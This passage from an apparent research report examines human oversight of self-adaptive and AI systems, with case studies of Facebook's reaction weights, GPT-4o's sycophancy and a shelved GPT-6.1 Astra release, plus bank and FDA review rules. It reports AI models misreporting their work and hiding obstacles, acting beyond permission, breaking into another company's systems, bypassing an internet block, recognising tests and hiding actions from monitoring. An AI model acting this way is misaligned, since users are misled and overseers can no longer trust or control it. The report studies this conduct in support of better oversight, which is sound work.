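These experiments all tested people who judged one case at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people use data from days or weeks of operation to retrain or redesign a system. Their framework also has a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a role similar to systemic oversight, a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Periodic review of adaptation goals is mostly systemic oversight, which far fewer experiments have studied. The Dagstuhl group treated the difficulties of auditors and other reviewers who don't work in real time as an open question.

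The results apply best to the part of a review where judges examine sampled decisions. Suppose 2% of DeltaIoT's decisions are wrong and the judges can see the system's choices. If they recognised only 20% of the errors, as the least experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, they would have a 33% chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 100, compared with 87% for perfect judges. Nobody knows whether seeing the system's radio configurations misleads people as much as seeing suggested mammogram ratings does, but the possibility is a good reason to hide the system's choices from the judges.

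The results apply less well to asking people what they want, because no machine gives them an answer. The existing goals could still act as a suggestion if people saw them first. Reviewers also have more time, which may help, but none of the experiments above varied time in a way that would show how much it helps.

A short experiment also can't show how reviewers change over the years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A reviewer's performance in the first three months may therefore be a poor guide to their performance two years later.

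*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare events where those abilities matter most. An engineer who last configured DeltaIoT by hand three years ago may no longer recognise a poor configuration. Periodic reviewers practise even less often than people who supervise a system every day, so the argument may apply more strongly to them. One low-effort precaution would be for reviewers to configure a few sampled cases themselves before seeing any of the system's options.

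### Explanations tested with people

Evidence is mixed on whether people review a system's choices better when the system explains them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both groups with AI saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this explanation. But the generic system still shifted choices towards men, even though its explanation showed that applicants got points for being male.

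*History-Aware Explanations*, by Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, starts from the problem that self-adaptive systems can surprise users, who may not understand or agree with what the systems do. In *The Human in the Loop*, Evers tested one remedy by notifying 62 participants before and after the software adapted. The participants had no preference for a particular design but clearly appreciated being able to understand and control the adaptations. This finding is useful for designing an interface that people will accept, but it is weak evidence about how well they review, because someone can appreciate a clear explanation of a wrong decision.

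A contrastive explanation, which explains why the system chose one option instead of another, may suit goal reviews better. In the earlier made-up example, configuration B beat configuration A under one pair of weights. The explanation would be that B saves 0.8 millicoulombs but loses 20 more packets in every hundred. A building manager can judge whether the saving is worth the lost packets without knowing what a utility function is. If it isn't, the weights are probably wrong.

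None of the experiments above tested this advantage, which is inferred from how such explanations work. Such an explanation would also contain nothing to alert the manager to the guards' alarms, which the goals leave out.

### Models of when to involve or inform a person

Some research on self-adaptive systems models people mathematically. *Reasoning about Human Participation* uses formal games to analyse when a system should involve a person. *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* modifies Rainbow, a self-adaptation framework, so that operators can carry out tasks that are hard to automate. The decision to involve an operator should account for training, attention and ability, which vary between people and may change in the same person.

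The same reasoning can help to decide when an explanation is worth a supervisor's time. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *k* the cost of reading an explanation. If explanations raise the chance of catching an error from *h*₀ to *h*₁, and don't lead the supervisor to overrule more good decisions, they are worthwhile when

*e* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀) × *L* > *k*

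Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, and an explanation raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 70%. Each explanation then prevents 0.6 units of harm on average. If reading one takes time worth 1 unit, explaining every decision is not worthwhile. For a group of unusual decisions of which 10% are wrong, each explanation prevents 3 units of harm on average, so it is worth reading. An explanation that makes wrong decisions more convincing, so that *h*₁ is lower than *h*₀, does harm even if reading it takes no time.

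Models like this show which quantities matter and how they combine, but the values of *h*₀ and *h*₁ have to come from experiments with people. The mixed results on explanations suggest that *h*₁ could be higher or lower than *h*₀.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Many laws and policies rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, a leading critic of this approach, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. Green and other critics, as summarised by Sterz and colleagues, argue that there is little evidence that people and AI systems together reliably make better decisions than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones, and training or confidence scores help only inconsistently. Promising oversight may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Ironically, the people whose imperfections a system was meant to overcome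 end up supervising it.

This could happen in a self-adaptive system without anyone intending it. The university's managers might feel comfortable about DeltaIoT because somebody signs a review every ninety days. If the reviewer only looks at packet loss and energy use, the guards keep missing alarms, and other people are less likely to ask about the problem because the review has been signed. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. The critics therefore want institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

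There is good evidence that overseers often fail, at least on single decisions. It is plausible that oversight also legitimises flawed systems, but this is harder to establish. The experiments measure how people respond to advice, and don't test whether organisations adopt worse systems because someone has promised to watch them.

The standard that oversight has to meet also matters. Gaube and colleagues list three, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system could alone. Oversight often falls short of the third. In one experiment that *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A goal reviewer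 doesn't need to meet the third standard, because the job doesn't include choosing better configurations than DeltaIoT does. The reviewer has to find out whether the guards' needs have changed, a question that DeltaIoT doesn't answer. Green's criticism therefore seems strongest against having people check individual outputs by hand, and less decisive against goal validation.

### Training, independence and better evidence

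A common reply to Green is that organisations can improve oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators identified errors by automated systems, so failure isn't inevitable. Support for particular improvements varies considerably.

The mammogram experiment suggests that expertise helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which the odds of automation bias were much lower at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09). If the less trained residents had shown the bias in half of their decisions, the more trained residents would have shown it in about 8% of theirs. The study was small and used written cases instead of images. Neither result shows that an afternoon's course would help reviewers, since medical training takes years.

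How the training begins may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour, and discusses prompting users to think slowly and deliberately. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust. Trainers could do the reverse and start new reviewers on cases where the system failed.

The case for independent reviewers is mostly indirect. The 13 professionals who put their employer first give reason to worry about reviewers who answer to the person who chose the goals. But the experiment did not compare employees with outsiders, who might have better intentions but know less about what the guards need.

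There is somewhat better evidence for changing what reviewers see. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from this set. For DeltaIoT, a similar display might show three good configurations without marking the one the system ranks highest.

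EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data about their performance and possible biases. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre had asked for feedback, but the experiment didn't test whether it would have improved their choices.

### AI-assisted review

AI systems can also do part of the reviewing. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a language model that evaluated answers to patients' questions about surgery. Its classifications came close to those of physicians, and it could handle far more answers. But language models may favour their own output, give different judgments after small changes in the task's wording, and be less reliable on subjective or safety-sensitive questions. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI system it evaluates.

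An invented example shows how a screening program could shorten a periodic review. At three minutes each, checking DeltaIoT's 13,000 decisions by hand would take 650 hours. Suppose 130 are wrong, and the program flags 80% of those along with 5% of the good ones. People would then have to check about 750 decisions in roughly 37 hours, and could find up to 104 of the errors.

The 26 errors the program missed might all be of one kind, especially if it had learned from the same data as the system it was screening. Reviewers would therefore still need to check a random sample of the decisions the program had passed.

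People also have to judge what the assistant tells them, which reintroduces automation bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who could see the output of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. It found that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult. An assistant that only selects cases for people to examine seems safer in this respect than one that also recommends a verdict. Li and colleagues suggest that language models could also support users by showing them the likely effects of a change, so that they can correct it before it takes effect.

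### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers perform. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats oversight quality as something to measure. The Dagstuhl group proposed comparing interfaces and recording how well overseers detect errors and how long they take to resolve them.

One way to do this is to hide known faults among the sampled decisions, although this is a synthesis and not a tested procedure. If reviewers found 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise but much better than a guess, and repeating the test would show whether performance was slipping. The results would also provide some of the evidence needed to answer Green's criticism.

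A test of goal validation is harder to design, because the planted fault has to be in the goals. The organisers could give reviewers this year's interviews with the guards and an old ranking of the goals that no longer matches what the guards say. A reviewer who reported that packet loss and energy use were within their limits and recommended no change would fail the test.

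## Case reports from deployed systems

A test with planted faults can show whether reviewers find a problem, but not what their organisation does about it. Some evidence of how organisations respond comes from deployed systems whose goals or training signals went wrong, where enough became public to reconstruct what happened. Facebook took about three years to stop angry emojis from promoting posts in its news feed. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days in April 2025, and in September 2026 it cancelled the release of a new model after internal tests.

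Only the Facebook case concerns a system that adapted while it ran. The OpenAI cases concern successive rounds of training, and each released model kept the same weights until the company replaced it. The comparison is still useful because both followed the same steps. People had an objective, engineers chose measurable signals to stand for it, training optimised the model against those signals, and reviewers had to accept or reject the result. The main difference is that reviewers have an easier job when they can reject a new model before its release, because users then keep the old one. A periodic review of a running system often finds a fault that has been doing harm for weeks.

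### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook wanted people to engage with their feeds because its business depended on it. In 2016 it added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as alternatives to the "like" button. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, based on internal documents, that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes.

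The weights were in effect an adaptation goal. A much simplified version would be:

score = likes + 5 × (other reactions)

Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 4 loves, and a false rumour about a school gets 20 likes and 25 angry reactions. With each love or angry reaction counted as five likes, the photo scores 120 and the rumour 145, so the rumour ranks higher. If an angry reaction counted as one like, the rumour would score 45, and if it counted for nothing, 20.

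The higher weight made some sense. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people choose the other reactions less often than the default "like", so each one is a stronger sign of interest. But readers may be angry about an injustice that a careful article has exposed, or about something a stranger made up, and the formula treated both kinds of anger as a reason to show the post to more people.

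The feed also promoted posts likely to draw such reactions, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains. More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem and might have made it worse, because the system would have become better at finding provocative posts. In the terms of the DeltaIoT review table, this was a case where predictions could match outcomes while the goal was wrong.

The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that company researchers, studying a broader change to the ranking, found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which earned comments and reactions. The goal itself helped to cause this drift, because people who write posts for a living learn what the managing system rewards, unlike the radio links in DeltaIoT.

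A Facebook employee warned early on that the weighting could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* reports that data scientists later confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained about the wider ranking system, and a team of data scientists passed on his complaints in a memo about the ranking's "unhealthy side effects".

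Staff changed the weights repeatedly between 2017 and 2020, until an angry reaction had a weight of zero. The correction took about three years, although an engineer could presumably have edited the number in minutes. A plausible explanation is that the company could quickly and precisely measure any engagement lost by lowering the weight, while the harm was spread over many users and hard to count. The reaction weights were also only one of several causes. The data scientists concluded that heavy weighting of reshared posts made the angry voices louder, so a review that covered only emojis would have missed part of the problem.

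Press coverage oversimplified the story. Fortune (2021) presented the five-to-one weight as the basic formula behind the spread of anger on Facebook. But "love" had the same weight, and the Cato commentary notes that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so it did far more to promote posts overall. This is a fair objection to the claim that the formula mainly promoted anger, but a weaker reply to Facebook's own researchers, whose finding was about the kind of post that attracts angry reactions. The rumour in the example rises because of its own reactions, however many loves baby photos get.

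### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, the company wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The written goal was therefore sound, but the training signals used as proxies for it were flawed, and so were the tests.

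OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of both. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

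A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 15%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by about 0.76 to 0.65. Suppose engineers instead test three signals separately, each at 15%, and approve them all. If all three score the answers as the ratings do, their combined weight is 45% and the flattering answer scores higher, by about 0.74 to 0.67. Testing each signal alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to review the combined system as well as its parts.

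According to OpenAI, many users had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in these conversations than in one about a holiday plan. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger. A user who really had an eating disorder might well have given that answer a thumbs-up.

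Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related issues, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

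The figures were good, but testers were uneasy about the model. The company launched it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The favourable A/B results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had used as a training signal. Good ratings were therefore weak evidence that the model had improved, much like the rising proxy scores in the overoptimisation experiments.

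The testers' unease came from a more independent source, though it may have been vague. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty models and 15% of sound ones, and faulty and sound models pass the A/B tests equally often. The reviewer then learns nothing about the fault from the A/B result, but the testers' unease multiplies the odds of a fault by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 31%. A risk of that size would justify a delay of a week or two to find out what the testers had noticed.

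OpenAI corrected the model quickly once users had it. The company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for about four days, long enough to reach many of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

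OpenAI promised to change its review so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. The company had not announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference. It said it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

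OpenAI openly admits a bad decision, which makes its account more credible than a typical company statement. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. It said only that the changes "may have played a part", and in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are consistent, since a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, not whether the advice served them well a month later. Neither statement includes an experiment that removes one change at a time to see which mattered.

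### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can carry out long tasks with little help. The objective for such an agent includes continuing when it meets an obstacle, which can conflict with staying within what the user has authorised and reporting honestly on what it did.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The company based a test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The test measured whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. On the launch page, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none.

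The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reproduces. According to the report, the company had planned to launch the model in October, and it was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in researchers' internal tests, it did worse in two areas. It sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would go ahead without permission or use external tools even when that might be unsafe.

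OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In an interview with the Journal, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up too easily. Astra had become less lazy. This trade-off resembles the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives, where a gain on one attribute comes at the expense of another. But OpenAI has not said which training signals caused the change, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the company still planned to investigate.

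The company's quoted words were milder than the press reports. The Journal wrote of "higher levels of deception". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short in staying within scope and in "how it communicates back to the user". Both may describe the same test results, and the Journal's wording may paraphrase Jain. Outsiders can't judge how serious the regression was without seeing the results.

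Some readers also confused the decision with a separate event. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported, from the company's statement, that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

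Users eventually got their correction as a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's summary of its alignment tests. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of them, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this type of behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". So the released model still had at least one problem of the same general kind as GPT-6.1's, though the problem may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. In the summary, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, which makes the favourable results harder to trust.

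An earlier model is a weak standard for comparison if it has faults too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued after an explicit reminder that the targets were out of scope.

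The institute used different tasks from OpenAI's and ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so these results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 0%. A model can stay within its limits in one kind of situation and exceed them in another. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If GPT-6.1 had only matched its predecessor on OpenAI's tests, it could still have been unsafe by the institute's.

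### From warning to correction

In all three cases, people inside the company had doubts early. Facebook's researchers raised theirs soon after the weights changed, and OpenAI's testers and researchers raised theirs before launch. The doubts differed in how much they affected decisions. Facebook weighed them against engagement for years. OpenAI went ahead with the April 2025 launch because A/B tests were favourable, but stopped a release in September 2026 because of such doubts. The main condition missing in the first two cases was causal power, one of the four that Sterz and colleagues describe for effective oversight, although OpenAI's testers also lacked a clear idea of what was wrong.

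The rules OpenAI adopted in May 2025 may not explain why its two decisions differed. The later decision fits those rules, which listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. But the Hugging Face incident and its aftermath had put OpenAI under heavy pressure by then, and it might have shelved the model under the old rules too. The evidence in 2026 was also easier to act on, because researchers had named two specific faults, whereas the testers in 2025 had only a feeling.

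The type of system affects how quickly people can undo a mistake. OpenAI had kept the previous GPT-4o and could restore it in a day. Facebook could restore an old ranking weight just as easily, but not the old feed, because publishers had learned to write for the new ranking. Reviewers therefore have more reason to review a system early if it changes its surroundings, before people have adapted to its goals.

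### The limits of case reports

Three cases can show that a particular kind of failure happens and suggest how. The GPT-4o update shows that good test results and satisfied users don't guarantee a good model. But case reports can't show how often reviews fail, because the reported cases are a very unrepresentative sample of reviews.

Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. The Facebook documents became public through disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a similar fault at a company without such disclosures might have stayed private. Even a company's own records can be incomplete. According to The Straits Times, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected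 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Successful reviews are also easy to miss. If a tester notices a fault and an engineer corrects it the same week, there is no incident to write about. The GPT-6.1 decision became news partly because major developers rarely abandon a release over safety. Suppose 10 of 100 reviews fail, and half of the failures but only one in thirty of the successes become public. Readers would hear of five failures and three successes, and might conclude that most reviews fail even though 90 of the 100 worked.

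It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious incidents if OpenAI had released it, or the company's other safeguards might have caught nearly all of them. Comparing Facebook's feed before and after a change in the weights wouldn't settle the question, because the news and the users changed during the same years. A randomised experiment that gave some users the old weights and others the new ones could measure the effect of showing people different posts. It would miss most of the effect on what publishers chose to write, because both groups would still see posts by publishers who wrote for the ranking that most people had.

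Companies could make this evidence less selective by logging every review before its outcome is known. Each entry would record the doubts people raised, the decision and the reasons for it, and someone would later add what happened over the following months. The log would then include successes that drew no attention and doubts that turned out to be unfounded. It would still omit faults that nobody noticed, but it would show how often a tester's vague unease had been justified.

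## Who reviews, and on what authority

Somebody has to keep the log of reviews, and a tester's unease changes nothing unless somebody with authority has to respond to it. In a self-adaptive system, that authority is often split among several people. On the DeltaIoT campus, the guards know about the missed alarms, the developer knows how to change the classifier, and the university's managers pay for the network. None of them could find and correct the outdated goal alone.

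### Six roles

A review of goals and models needs people in six roles. This list of roles is a synthesis, but most of them appear in the regulations and proposals discussed below.

- The objective owner decides what the system is for and which trade-offs are acceptable.
- The operator runs it from day to day and sees the alerts and manual overrides.
- The developer builds and retrains the learned models, and knows what a change would involve.
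- The independent checker tests the evidence and has no stake in the result.
- The people affected know about consequences that the performance charts leave out.
- The person with stopping power can switch the system off, or to a safe setting, without asking permission.

One person can hold several roles in a small organisation, but some combinations defeat the purpose of review. A developer who checks their own classifier will tend to repeat the assumptions they built into it. An objective owner who also checks the goals has to report any mistake they find as their own.

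### A worked allocation for DeltaIoT

Suppose the head of campus services owns the objectives, the university's network team operates DeltaIoT, and a contractor develops its classifier. The checker is an engineer from another department who reports to the university's internal auditors. The decisions could be divided like this:

| Question | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Who records the reasons |
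|---|---|---|---|
| Do the goals still match what people want? | The checker, from interviews | The head of campus services | The checker |
| Are the models still good enough? | The operator and developer, using decisions the checker sampled | The operator, unless the checker objects | The checker |
| Should a correction go live? | The developer | The head of campus services, once the people who asked for it confirm its wording | The operator |
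| Should the system stop now? | Nobody, since a reasonable worry is enough | The operator on duty or the head of security | Whoever stopped it, within a day |
| Should it start again? | The developer | The head of campus services and the checker together | The checker |

Under this table, the checker would interview the guards, learn about the alarms and report that no goal covers them. The developer would estimate that protecting messages from the motes beside doors would use 4% more battery charge (an invented figure), and the head of campus services would decide that the protection is worth the extra battery use. Before the operator installed the new goal, the guards would read a plain description of it, such as "at night, at least 99 of every 100 messages from these six doors must arrive". This confirmation, which the ActivFORMS procedure lacked, might reveal that the guards had meant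 eight doors.

The head could also refuse, perhaps because the university plans to replace the door sensors next month. The checker would then record the refusal and the reason, and the guards could appeal to the university's safety committee. Without a way to appeal, the owner of an outdated goal could keep it.

One person can stop self-adaptation, but restarting it takes two, because a mistaken stop does little harm here. Running the network on its fallback settings unnecessarily for a week would use about 38% more battery charge than self-adaptation. An ambulance service couldn't make stopping this easy, since a mistaken stop could delay ambulances.

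### How practitioners involve people

The best evidence on how companies divide this work is a survey by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022). Between November 2020 and July 2022 they invited 355 practitioners from their professional networks, and 184 in 21 countries answered. The results below come from the 100 who had worked with a concrete self-adaptive system.

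People remain involved in most of these systems. In one survey question, 31 respondents said that most of the self-adaptive solutions in their organisation were semi-automated, and 47 said they were a mixture of semi-automated and fully automated. Nineteen said they were fully automated. Three chose "other", and one of them wrote that the system was fully automated until the first incident.

Some respondents described how people and software divide the work. In a mining company, an engineer has to approve the software's results before the mining and plant teams act on them. Elsewhere, the software sends an alert with a suggested remedy and a person carries it out. In another case, users define every action the system may take, and the system only chooses whether and when to take it. This last arrangement resembles pre-approval, and people make most of the judgements before the system runs.

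The survey also asked how people made sure they could trust the systems they built. Ninety-one gave usable answers, which mentioned 152 techniques:

| Technique | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Extensive testing | 58 |
| Monitoring and alerts while the system runs | 27 |
| Human supervision | 22 |
| Benchmarking | 10 |
| Rigorous design and development | 10 |
| Trust in third-party software | 8 |
| Continuous testing during operation | 6 |
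| Limits on what the system may do | 5 |
| Verification | 3 |
| Mitigation strategies, such as automatic rollback | 3 |

Most of these techniques check whether a system works as its engineers intended. They could reveal an outdated classifier but would do little to reveal an outdated goal. Supervision was also sometimes temporary. One respondent wrote "Human supervision until confident", and another described reducing it gradually after a system went live. This is sensible for finding early faults, but once people trust a system, its goals may go unreviewed for years.

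Most of these systems don't seem to handle changing goals. Only 15 of the 100 respondents used self-adaptation to deal with changes in business goals, compared with 78 who used it to improve performance. Weyns and colleagues suspect that companies haven't yet fully used self-adaptation for larger changes, but also suggest that business goals may be too high-level for systems that mostly solve technical problems. Either way, people have to notice when business goals change and translate those changes into new settings.

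### What self-reports leave out

The survey is large but provides limited information about reviews. It had no questions about who may change a system's goals, who may stop the system, or whether anyone checks the goals at regular intervals, so a company with excellent quarterly reviews could have given the same answers as a company with none.

The question's wording may also have influenced the answers on trust. It gave "extensive testing or human supervision" as examples, and these came first and third in the results. Even so, respondents mentioned human supervision only 22 times in 91 answers. They described their methods briefly, though, so some may have used supervision without mentioning it.

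Programmers and project managers were the largest groups in the survey sample. They know how their systems work, but may not know what happened to a user's complaint after it reached the help desk. A participant in the pilot warned that answers might depend on a person's role in the engineering team. Nobody surveyed the people affected by the systems, whose answers might have differed more than those from different engineering roles.

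Recruiting through researchers' networks probably favoured companies with an interest in the subject. The survey also ended before language-model agents became common in industry. A better study of reviews would examine records of actual decisions to see, for example, who approved the last ten changes to a goal and what evidence they saw.

### United States bank guidance

Banks have a longer history of formal model reviews. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan can lose a lot of money if its customers or the economy change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on this risk in 2011.

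OCC (2011) told banks to review each model at least once a year. The people validating a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. They should have explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to someone senior. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar or tightly restrict the model's use until these were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too severe.

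The OCC also said that a bank shouldn't rely on a model's users to raise problems, because they tend to look at whatever affects their own results or pay and rarely object to an error that benefits them. On the DeltaIoT campus, a building manager with a budget for batteries would quickly report high energy use, but might never ask whether saving energy had made the system worse for the guards. Overrides are more useful evidence than complaints. If users often reject a model's output, or get better results when they do, the model probably needs revision.

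Regulators withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with a shorter text, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge, critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about changes. But it drops the annual review. The timing of reviews now depends on the model's purpose, its methods, how often it changes and what data the bank has.

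The new text is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The text also excludes generative and agentic AI. As of July, the regulators were still planning to request information about banks' use of such systems, according to the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

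A good argument for dropping the fixed interval is that the best interval for a bank's largest credit model is unlikely to suit a minor forecast. But a bank that sets its own intervals should still schedule reviews in advance, so that they don't depend on somebody noticing a problem.

Most of the guidance concerns model fidelity. Validators compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if the two differ too much. Some of the guidance concerns goal validation. Development should start from a clear statement of purpose, users should periodically review whether the model is still relevant, and the Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it. A change in products, clients or markets can prompt another review, as can a new use for an old model. The 2026 text doesn't specify who can halt a model, so each bank has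 to decide that itself.

### Change control plans for medical software

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is awkward for software with a learned model, which may need retraining several times a year. Since late 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

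In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests and results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If a later change follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer can install it without another submission.

A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. If the retrained version finds only 89%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants doctors to use the program to rule strokes out, that is a new intended use, and the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

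These plans resemble the evolution requirements in Souza and colleagues' ambulance example, where engineers wrote down permitted changes beforehand. But the medical plans also require a regulator's approval, and they set a minimum result that would prevent the repeated loosening the ambulance rule allows.

The plan mainly requires a check of the model's fidelity for each change. Goals are validated when the FDA first considers the intended use, and again if the manufacturer proposes a different one. The plan itself doesn't require anyone to ask doctors each year whether the program still serves them. The manufacturer can withdraw a version, a hospital can stop using it, and the FDA can order a recall if the device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

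### The European Union's AI Act

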